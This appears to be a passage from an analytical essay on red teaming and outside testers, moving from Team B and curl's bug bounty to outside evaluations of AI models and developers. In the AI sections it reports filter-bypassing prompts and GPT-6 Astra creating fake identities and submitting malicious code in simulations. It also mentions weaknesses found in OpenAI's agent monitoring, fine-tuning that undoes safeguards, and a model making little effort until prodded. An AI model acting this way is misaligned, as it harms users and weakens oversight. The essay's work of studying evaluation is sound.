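The submarine argument correctly assumes that a lack of reports doesn't prove the absence of a threat, as the type C flaws showed. But a lack of reports gives no reason to believe in one particular threat over any other that would be equally invisible. Since any failure to find the system could count as a sign of how well the Soviets had hidden it, no evidence could have changed the panel's mind.

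Pipes defended the panel in *Team B*, a 1986 article in the magazine *Commentary*. He argued that its job had been to make the best case for a different view, and that its main subject was Soviet thinking, not the number of bombers. Some evidence supports him. The CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s, and war plans that became public after the Cold War show that the Warsaw Pact expected to use nuclear weapons early and on a large scale. However, a plan for fighting a war isn't evidence that leaders expected to win it or meant to start it. His defence is also weaker because many readers took the panel's report as a correction of the CIA rather than as one side of a debate.

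The CIA made some of the same mistakes as Team B. An internal review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates had overstated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B may have pushed the later estimates upwards, but it can't fully explain the error, which began before the panel met.

Status probably helped Team B. The CIA sent fairly junior analysts to debate the panel's well-known members, and Cahn quotes an official who compared the result to a high-school football team playing professionals. In the Chinese government project, junior testers faced senior engineers as defenders. In both cases, an observer could have guessed from status alone which side would have the advantage.

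When the Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the exercise in 1978, it complained that the panel represented only one point of view. A second panel, of people who thought the CIA was exaggerating the threat, would have let readers compare the two. It might have been just as wrong, but if the panels had erred in opposite directions, it would at least have been obvious that the choice of panelists could determine the conclusion.

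### Invalid reports and the curl project

Most false alarms are minor, and an organization that invites reports from anyone will get a lot of them. A hacker can send a doubtful report to a bug bounty in a few minutes, while the company may need hours to find that it is wrong. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) examines rules that would give hackers a reason to check their own work, such as limiting how many reports a person can send or admitting only people with a good record.

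Curl is free software for transferring data, and many other programs use it. Its security team has seven members, most of whom have other jobs. The project began offering bounties for vulnerability reports in 2019, and *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) says it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, considered the bounties a success until sending a report took almost no effort and people began submitting reports that AI had written and nobody had checked.

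By then only about 5 percent of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, and that came to between 30 and 240 person-hours for every real flaw. AI was only part of the problem. Stenberg classed about 20 percent of the reports as "AI slop", and the remaining 75 percent didn't describe vulnerabilities either, although some must have described ordinary bugs.

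Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked somewhat better, but not well enough. In January 2026 curl received seven reports in sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and it stopped paying bounties at the end of the month.

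A ban on AI-assisted reports would also have kept out useful ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a news story that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The people who sent them had presumably read what the AI wrote before passing it on.

Within a few months the false reports had nearly disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16 percent, even though almost everyone was now using AI and reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have put off people who were only after money. But AI models were also getting much better at finding bugs, and maintainers of many other projects were seeing the same rise in good reports, so curl's rule change probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

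Good reports were harder to deal with than bad ones because the team could not throw them out. By October the key maintainers were close to exhaustion. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complained that AI models were trying strange combinations of options that no real user would choose, and that the people running them treated every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. He planned to reject more of these reports, but he could not reject them all because a reporter can appeal to the organizations that run the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

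The same flood of reports contained at least one serious warning. That month, the team scheduled its next release several weeks early because of a report of a high-severity flaw, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The project had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explained to people who objected to AI that ignoring real vulnerabilities because of how they were found would endanger users.

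### When a false alarm is partly true

In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which the team sorted as follows:

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) judged the reports to be of high quality, though they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The false alarm rate was 89 percent if it includes every report that didn't describe a vulnerability, but only 9 percent if it is limited to reports with nothing wrong behind them. The one completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw it warned about.

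The result also depends on curl's standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Curl had recently begun to count unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 might have been classed as minor vulnerabilities a year earlier. An organization can lower its apparent number of threats this way without fixing anything, and an outsider who disagrees with the new standard may look careless. Curl's change seems reasonable, because no user had run into most of these bugs and the team still meant to fix them. The FAA's managers could have argued similarly that a bomb in a cluttered bag was an unfair test.

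### Missed threats and false alarms

Suppose a report has probability *p* of being right, that ignoring a real threat would cost *L*, and that checking the report costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > c$$

When 5 percent of the reports curl received were genuine, checking one was worthwhile only if missing an average flaw would be more than 20 times as bad as doing the check. At 15 percent, the figure fell to about seven. A bomb on an aircraft would do so much harm that almost any plausible warning of one is worth checking.

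Deciding what to believe involves a similar choice. Imagine that the hospital receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are real, and can judge them by a strict or a lenient standard:

| Standard | Real threats accepted, of 10 | False alarms accepted, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 9 |
| Lenient | 9 | 45 |

Under the lenient standard, an organization catches three more threats and accepts 36 more false alarms. That standard is better if missing a threat does more than 12 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. Organizations tend to become more lenient just after a disaster and stricter just after spending heavily on an imaginary threat, but neither change makes them better at telling real threats from false ones.

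Better evidence can help an organization avoid both dismissing true warnings and believing false ones. Anyone who doubted the FAA's red team could have packed a fake bomb in a cluttered suitcase and watched whether the screener found it. Bug reports to curl now often include a working demonstration, which shows that the bug exists even if people still disagree about whether it matters. Nobody could test what Soviet leaders intended, so readers of Team B's report had to rely on the reputations of the people who wrote it. Such a claim should meet a stricter standard before anyone spends heavily on it, though it may still justify looking for evidence.

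The formula also leaves out the limit on a team's time. If the hospital can check only 20 of its 100 warnings and picks them at random, it will find two of the 10 real threats on average. Another 100 false warnings would reduce that to one. False alarms therefore cause missed threats by taking up time the team could have spent on real ones. Adding outsiders makes this worse unless the organization also adds people to read their warnings.

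A busy manager who saves time by trusting warnings from staff and doubting those from outsiders would dismiss the findings that the organization hired an outsider to get. This would happen even if the approach were accurate on average, as it could be, since newcomers make mistakes about a system they don't know. If staff didn't think of a flaw, they are likely to find it implausible for the same reason, so their first reaction is a poor guide to whether it is real. A demonstration, or a second opinion from someone who has seen that kind of flaw before, is a better guide.

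Curl has also tried to make its mistakes easier to correct. Since late October 2026, the team has handled reports of minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can comment before it reaches a verdict. It will reconsider a rejected report if somebody makes a convincing case, as Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). More people can help check the reports this way, but attackers can read them too. The team therefore still handles the most serious flaws in private, where it relies on its own few members to recognize them.

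## What outside testers have found in AI models and companies

AI developers usually choose their own outside testers and decide what to show them. OpenAI has used outside testers for major releases since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company picks these testers and what it asks them to do.

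### How OpenAI picks its testers

OpenAI hopes outsiders will find risks that nobody had thought of and ways around its safeguards, and will contribute expert knowledge and the judgement of people with less of a stake in the product. Before recruiting anyone, staff decide which areas to test based on what the new model might be able to do, how people will probably use it and what problems earlier models caused. Ideally they write a starting question for each area, of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", which amounts to a small threat model.

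The areas OpenAI wants tested largely determine whom it invites. For the language model GPT-4, it prioritized natural science, computer security and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. It may also choose testers who differ in education, gender, age, location and languages. Staff usually choose the first areas because they know the model and have seen its early results, but outsiders can later refine or expand the list of areas.

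A hospital that recruited in this order would go down its list of threats and invite an expert on ransomware and another on floods. It would have no reason to invite anyone who knew about photocopiers, though either expert might notice them by luck.

OpenAI's main remedy is to give some testers open-ended instructions. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test for this. When testers submit an example, staff check whether an existing policy covers it, and if none does, they decide whether to write one. This process is similar to the hospital's rule for recognizing a new kind of threat.

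Ahmad and colleagues count the voice imitation as a novel risk, but they don't say how long staff had already talked to the model. Almost anybody who talked to it for long enough might have heard the imitation. In another case, testers of DALL-E found a group of requests that got past its filter on sexual images. OpenAI already had a filter for that threat, so the testers had found a new example of a known threat.

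What testers can find also depends on which version of a model they receive:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards yet | What the model can do by itself | It is hard to use and unlike the product |
| Some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | It still differs from the product |
| Full safeguards, before release | Whether the filters around the model work too | It may lack the company's monitoring of users |
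| Released product | Whether everything works together | The public already has it |

OpenAI chooses the testers, the scope and the version, which is uncomfortably like the old system in Gujarat, where each plant chose its own auditor. Some testers also have their own interests, since early access to a model can help their research or business. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company.

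### Outside testing of the 2026 models

Developers publish "system cards", which describe how they tested a model and what safeguards it has. The cards for OpenAI's recent models suggest that the company has kept the general method but now relies more on established organizations and automated tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modelling, including biological and chemical threats.

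OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's safety using difficult requests drawn partly from human red teaming. It also reran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing and used its own automated attackers to look for new ones. Ahmad and colleagues recommended turning human discoveries into automated tests because a company can repeat such tests cheaply on each new model. But such a test can only show whether a known weakness has come back, so somebody still has to find new kinds of weakness.

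AISI's results show that an outside body can produce findings that a company might not have wanted publicized. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. No real systems were involved. OpenAI's own card lists tests for misaligned behaviour in realistic work settings, so the company was already looking for this broad kind of problem. AISI's main contribution was probably a new setting for testing it.

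A biosecurity group's test of the next model shows more clearly what happened after outside testers reported a problem. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. It tested a version with the separate biological filters turned off to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. The model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model to the public on November 17.

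This was quick compared with the response to the aviation red team, which waited years to learn what anyone had done with its reports. It is less clear that finding the gap required an outsider, since OpenAI's staff could have found it by running similar requests on the same version. The public was never exposed to the gap, because every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio's experience also seems to have helped. It had tested earlier models in the same unfiltered state and knew that they refused. A newcomer would have seen the low refusal rate but might not have known that it was unusual.

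### Red teams open to the public

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations, has tried recruiting testers much more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit ran with government partners in late 2024. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own red team can't cover harms well, because it may know too much about the system, include too few kinds of people, and sort harms into the developer's categories instead of the ones users would choose.

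| Exercise | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| US online exercise, with NIST | 457 adults living in the United States | Three language models, acting as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and TV guide |
| CAMLIS, a security conference | The 30 top scorers from the online exercise | Office software from four AI providers |
| Exercise with Singapore's media regulator | People in nine Asia-Pacific countries | Bias across languages and cultures |

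Anyone over 18 could enter the online exercise, and the organizers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. They gave everyone the same three tasks: get harmful advice about food, get false or absurd travel plans, and get the film guide to reveal the ending. A lawyer and an engineer may approach these tasks differently, but neither would earn points for noticing that the travel adviser kept a record of when users' homes would be empty. The Chinese risk expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed faced a similar but much stricter limit, a list of banned words.

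Inviting the top 30 to CAMLIS could also have reduced the variety among the testers, as choosing top scorers did in Hong and Page's model. Kennedy and colleagues say the 30 still came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but that doesn't show that they attacked the models in different ways, which is what matters for coverage.

Testers in the CAMLIS exercise attacked the software under six headings from a standard list of AI risks. The organizers also asked them to judge how useful the list was, which gave them a reason to mention anything that fit none of the headings. This could help with finding new kinds of threat.

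The best case for recruiting by background comes from the Asia-Pacific exercise. Majumdar and colleagues observe that most testing of AI models is in English, and that most employees who do it know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. Suppose that a chatbot repeats an insult that only Tamil speakers would recognize. Fifty testers who don't know Tamil have no chance of reporting it, and neither would 500. If five Tamil speakers take part and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is

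$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 0.83$$

The insult is a type C flaw for the first 50 testers, but recruiting the right people makes it possible to find. Those people don't have to come from outside the company. A developer with Tamil speakers on its staff could ask them, if it thought to and gave them the time.

A large crowd also finds more harms simply because it is large. If one person in 100 would find a certain harm, regardless of background, a team of ten has about a 10 percent chance of finding it and a crowd of 457 has a 99 percent chance. Like the 2023 DEF CON exercise, these events show that organizers can recruit a crowd and keep it busy. They don't separate the effect of the crowd's variety from the effect of its size, so they don't show whether variety mattered. No developer's staff attempted the same tasks for comparison, and Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many harms each group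 found. They do say that the Asia-Pacific exercise produced useful data for new tests, which the government of Singapore is developing further.

### From testing models to examining companies

Developers can use a powerful model internally long before they release it, so tests of finished products miss some of the danger. Outsiders have therefore begun to examine the companies themselves. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

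METR's most thorough examination concerned the speed of research at Anthropic. If AI accelerates AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is a plausible cause.

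In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it alone. This objection comes closer than any of the model tests to an outsider changing a threat model, because it added a route to harm that the argument had left out. The February report relied on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects, but anyone could have noticed the gap by reading the argument carefully.

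METR's research experience also helped. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used AI, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. An employee with the same experience could have made the same criticism.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied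 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The estimate was 1.97, just under the threshold of two. A single estimate that close can't show misreporting, as thousands of readings just under the legal limit did for auditors in Gujarat. Still, the public wording gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic itself had.

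METR found this out because it had unusual access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, unreleased models' benchmark scores, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

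A few weeks earlier, another METR team had much less information, and used only Anthropic's internal risk report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A reviewer who has only a report can find a flaw in its reasoning, as METR did in May, but will struggle to check its figures against the underlying data.

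METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said that it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The part that outsiders can most easily examine is a combined score from many benchmarks:

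| Estimate of how much faster the benchmark score was rising | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had no agreed figure. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the training run.

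### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed.

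The company's reason is plausible. A rival could learn a lot from a list of what slows Anthropic down, and faster rivals would worsen the problem METR was studying. But readers have to take much of the report on trust, as readers of Team B's did. They have some protection that Team B's readers lacked, because METR published its benchmark analysis and listed reasons the true figure could be higher or lower.

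METR's independence from Anthropic was good but incomplete. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

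The figures in the assessment came from Anthropic, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the outsiders did not spot something that insiders couldn't see. If anything, the outsiders started further from the answer. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

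METR mostly added to what the public knew. Cotra read the report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the published version. Anthropic had written in its documents for investors that it might "imminently" cross the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, five days after METR's report, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been planning to say this regardless of the report.

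### Whether an AI tester is a new kind of outsider

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, had found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital messages, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Finding the weakness took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing.

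The new attack on HAWK cut the expected work of breaking its smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million, although the larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers withdrew HAWK, which nobody was using yet. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) argues that the review process worked as it should.

By the four properties described earlier, the pair were fairly ordinary outsiders. Their employer and source of pay were different from those of HAWK's designers, and they had the same access as anyone else because the design was public. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mainly helped the model organize its work. The model's background is harder to classify. Its training covered a wide range of published research, so in one sense it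 had the experts' knowledge.

The model also seems to have found a flaw that experts had already partly described. Cryptographers had proved that a certain mathematical property would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether HAWK had that property in a usable form until the model showed that it did. The flaw was therefore an unseen instance of a kind that people could already name, rather than a type C flaw. Human researchers have also made late discoveries of this sort. In an earlier round of the same standards effort, they completely broke a candidate called SIKE with an hour of computation on a laptop.

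The model may have added persistence. Anthropic ran several copies in parallel. One copy had the key idea but rejected it too soon, while another kept working on the idea and found a way to use it. Copies of a language model can make different choices from the same starting point, so a second copy can be useful, like the second insider in the coverage example.

A human expert could also have persisted. At $100 an hour, $100,000 would pay a cryptographer for 1,000 hours, or about six months. HAWK's reviewers may have spent more time than that in total, or much less, but nobody has published the figure.

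### When the model shared the experts' assumptions

In a second project, Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best known attacks against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first it made little effort. Its messages explained that AES was the most studied cipher in existence and that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas and repeated the instruction several times over the next few days. It eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. (The full cipher is unaffected.)

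An expert might well have given up for the same reason. A model trained on what people have written picks up their assumptions along with their knowledge, including assumptions about where it is pointless to look. Here the useful outsider may have been the researcher, who was not a cryptographer and refused to accept that the problem was hopeless. The Pentagon's CHOP programme recruited young engineers with no knowledge of missile defence in the hope of a similar benefit. However, the cryptography results are among the strongest that Anthropic has found, and an announcement would be much less likely to include a project in which a persistent amateur urged a model to continue and got nothing.

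The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it worked. Ahmad and colleagues had warned in 2024 that people would need more and more expertise to judge what capable models produce.

### Comparing human and automated testers

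Ahmad and colleagues suggest using automated tools to produce many variations on a known attack cheaply, and people to test new abilities, where they are most useful because no reliable test exists yet. Automated testers can now do more than vary known attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that its designers built from a threat model and put through a security review, without planting any way in. Both models broke into it, though their safeguards were off and no one was defending the network.

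A human review had therefore left a route that AI could find. But all the testers in this evaluation were AI models, so it doesn't show whether a human red team with the same time would have found the route too. A test of 191 code-breaking tasks, which researchers from Anthropic and several universities released in July, has the same limit because its scores only compare models with one another. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones.

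Using AI to test a model doesn't automatically bring in an outside view. When OpenAI tests its models with automated attackers it built itself, it controls and funds those attackers and gives them inside access. They may also have been trained on much of the same material as the models they attack. The *HoF-Bench* results suggest that a developer could benefit from using a rival's model. It might benefit more from a person who knows something none of the models has learned, but the benchmark could not test this.

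### The comparison that is still missing

None of these exercises gave insiders and outsiders the same model, documents and hours. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra and METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic, but no group of employees spent the same amount of time on the same questions. The results show that outsiders find real problems in AI models and companies, but not how many of those problems one more employee would have found.

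A fair trial could use existing techniques. Employees, outsiders with similar training and outsiders from other professions would each test the same version of a model for the same week, and nobody would fix any flaws until the end. Judges who didn't know who had written each report would remove the false alarms, then compare the rest with a list of threats that the staff had drawn up beforehand. AI testers could form a fourth group. Researchers would have to compare them with people at equal time and again at equal cost, because running 50 copies of a model for an hour takes only an hour but costs a good deal of money.

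It would need more people than a developer normally invites. Suppose that the number of real problems each tester finds has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$, and that the trial should detect a difference of $\delta = 2$ between two groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 63$$

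people. The researchers could then combine individual lists into imaginary teams, as Briand and colleagues did with NASA's inspectors, and see whether mixed teams cover more than teams of one kind.

The public exercise in the United States had 457 participants, enough for seven groups of 63. A similar event could compare lawyers with engineers, or people who speak several languages with people who speak one, if the groups had equal hours and less restrictive tasks. To compare outsiders with insiders, a developer would also have to spare 63 of its own staff for a week, which is probably the hardest part to arrange.

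## How to staff an AI evaluation team

Nobody has run that trial, so an organization hiring AI evaluators today has to rely mostly on evidence from other kinds of testing. The main evaluation organizations hire for technical skill and recruit from a fairly small pool.

### Whom the evaluators hire

Britain's AI Security Institute has a team that attacks the safeguards of leading AI models. In an advertisement titled *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on September 30, 2026, the institute sought people who had done hands-on research with language models, published at top machine learning conferences and written clean code for experiments. It listed red teaming experience further down, among things strong candidates "may also have". The institute described all of these as examples, not requirements, and the emphasis makes sense for a job that largely consists of building automated attacks. Still,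 a career penetration tester with no publications might not apply. The institute's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, the companies whose safeguards the team tests.

AISI's *Careers* page invites applications from policy analysts and operations staff as well as researchers and engineers, and the institute also takes people on secondment or as consultants. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, a looser rule than GCHQ's. But some posts need security vetting, and even a counter-terrorism check usually requires two years of recent residence in Britain.

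In December 2025 the US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sought a wider mix of biologists, biosecurity and computer security experts, measurement specialists and AI researchers. It also offered guest positions to researchers who would not join the staff. But it often wanted domain knowledge in addition to technical skill. A NIST post in biological AI required research experience with such models and an understanding of biosecurity or national security, and few people have both. CAISI recruited for a specialist in computer attacks through a faster hiring procedure reserved for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

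METR relies heavily on practical tests in hiring. Its *Careers* page lists a coding screen, take-home work, technical interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. These tests give self-taught people a chance, as GCHQ's puzzle did, but they also mean, as the puzzle did, that everyone hired has succeeded at similar tasks.

### How alike the evaluators are

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites an earlier review of AI red teaming, which found that crowd workers tested for the easiest flaws, while the experts came mostly from universities and AI companies. Spelda and Stritecky add that repeating an exercise may not increase its coverage if the organizers assemble the team in the same way. The same problem arises when an organization adds a second insider, who tends to miss whatever the first one missed.

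The paper includes no new data, and a shared employer is only indirect evidence of a shared outlook. A cryptographer and a linguist who both used to work at OpenAI might search for threats quite differently. Comparing the threats that evaluators list when they work separately would be more convincing.

The people who advise governments on evaluation also belong to a small professional community. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's AI safety law, had 13 writers. By the time it came out, one had gone to Anthropic, one to a California state agency and two to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. An adviser on the report had gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread useful knowledge and may have improved the report. But an evaluator who is independent of a company this year may hope to work there next year. The California Assembly Privacy and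 Consumer Protection Committee described an early draft of a state bill that would have barred AI auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it.

The best argument for hiring from this circle is that an evaluator who can't get a model to do its best will miss dangers of every kind. Suppose a biologist asks a model for a dangerous procedure and it refuses. The biologist may conclude that the model is safe, while an engineer would know how to retrain it to answer. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safeguards. The engineer, however, may not know whether the procedure would work. For threats like this, the team needs both people working together. The coverage formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that everyone searches alone.

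Spelda and Stritecky suggest building more models that do one job, which would make it easier to recruit testers. For example, LinkedIn has a model that matches candidates to vacancies, and people who know about hiring are a fairly obvious choice to test it. Nobody can list the experts needed to test a general-purpose chatbot.

### Access, publication and legal protection

A tester's unusual background is of limited use if the developer only lets them type questions into a chat window. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's answers. With access to the model's internal workings, they can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break a safeguard, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and look for the causes of its behaviour. The paper also argues that auditors should see material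 from outside the model, such as its documentation, its training data and the company's own test results. METR's study of Anthropic relied on such company material, without any access to the unreleased models.

Giving outside red teamers more access creates more opportunities for leaks. It can also make them less independent, since those who start by reading the staff's test results may then search where the staff searched. They can avoid this by writing their own list of threats before they open the company's files.

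Many people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They risk losing their accounts or being sued if their tests break the terms of service. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed "safe harbours", in which developers promise not to punish research done in good faith. Spelda and Stritecky support the idea partly because it could bring in a wider range of people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) went further and called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass reports to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Curl's experience suggests that developers would also need staff to read all the reports.

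### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found no one qualified. The shortage of evaluators could therefore become a reason not to use them. The code also includes a form of safe harbour for outside researchers, and normally lets developers delay publication of the researchers' findings by no more than 30 business days.

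Illinois was the first American state to require independent safety audits of leading developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts. The Illinois audits start in January 2028. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state senate includes these terms:

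- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of leading models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may ban note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises.
- The company publishes the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

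These terms deal with the auditor's access better than with who chooses the auditor. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can pick a more lenient one the following year, as plants in Gujarat could. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following the developer's own published safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as coming from help with weapons, from cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI commits without supervision, or from an AI that evades control. An auditor who thought of another source of catastrophe would have no duty to report it.

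California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. These may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but no company has to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The other law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

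### A team of ten

Suppose a nonprofit can pay ten evaluators to test new models from several developers before release. All ten are outside the developers, so the nonprofit has to choose among backgrounds. Here an "insider" is someone with the usual training in AI research, and an "outsider" is someone without it. If each finds flaws at the rates in the earlier example, with 60 flaws of the familiar type A and 40 of the neglected type B, the teams can expect to find:

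| Team of ten | Type A found | Type B found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 insiders | 59.9 | 16.1 | 76.0 |
| 7 insiders, 3 outsiders | 59.8 | 30.4 | 90.2 |
| 5 insiders, 5 outsiders | 59.4 | 34.8 | 94.2 |
| 3 insiders, 7 outsiders | 58.4 | 37.2 | 95.6 |
| 10 outsiders | 53.6 | 38.9 | 92.4 |

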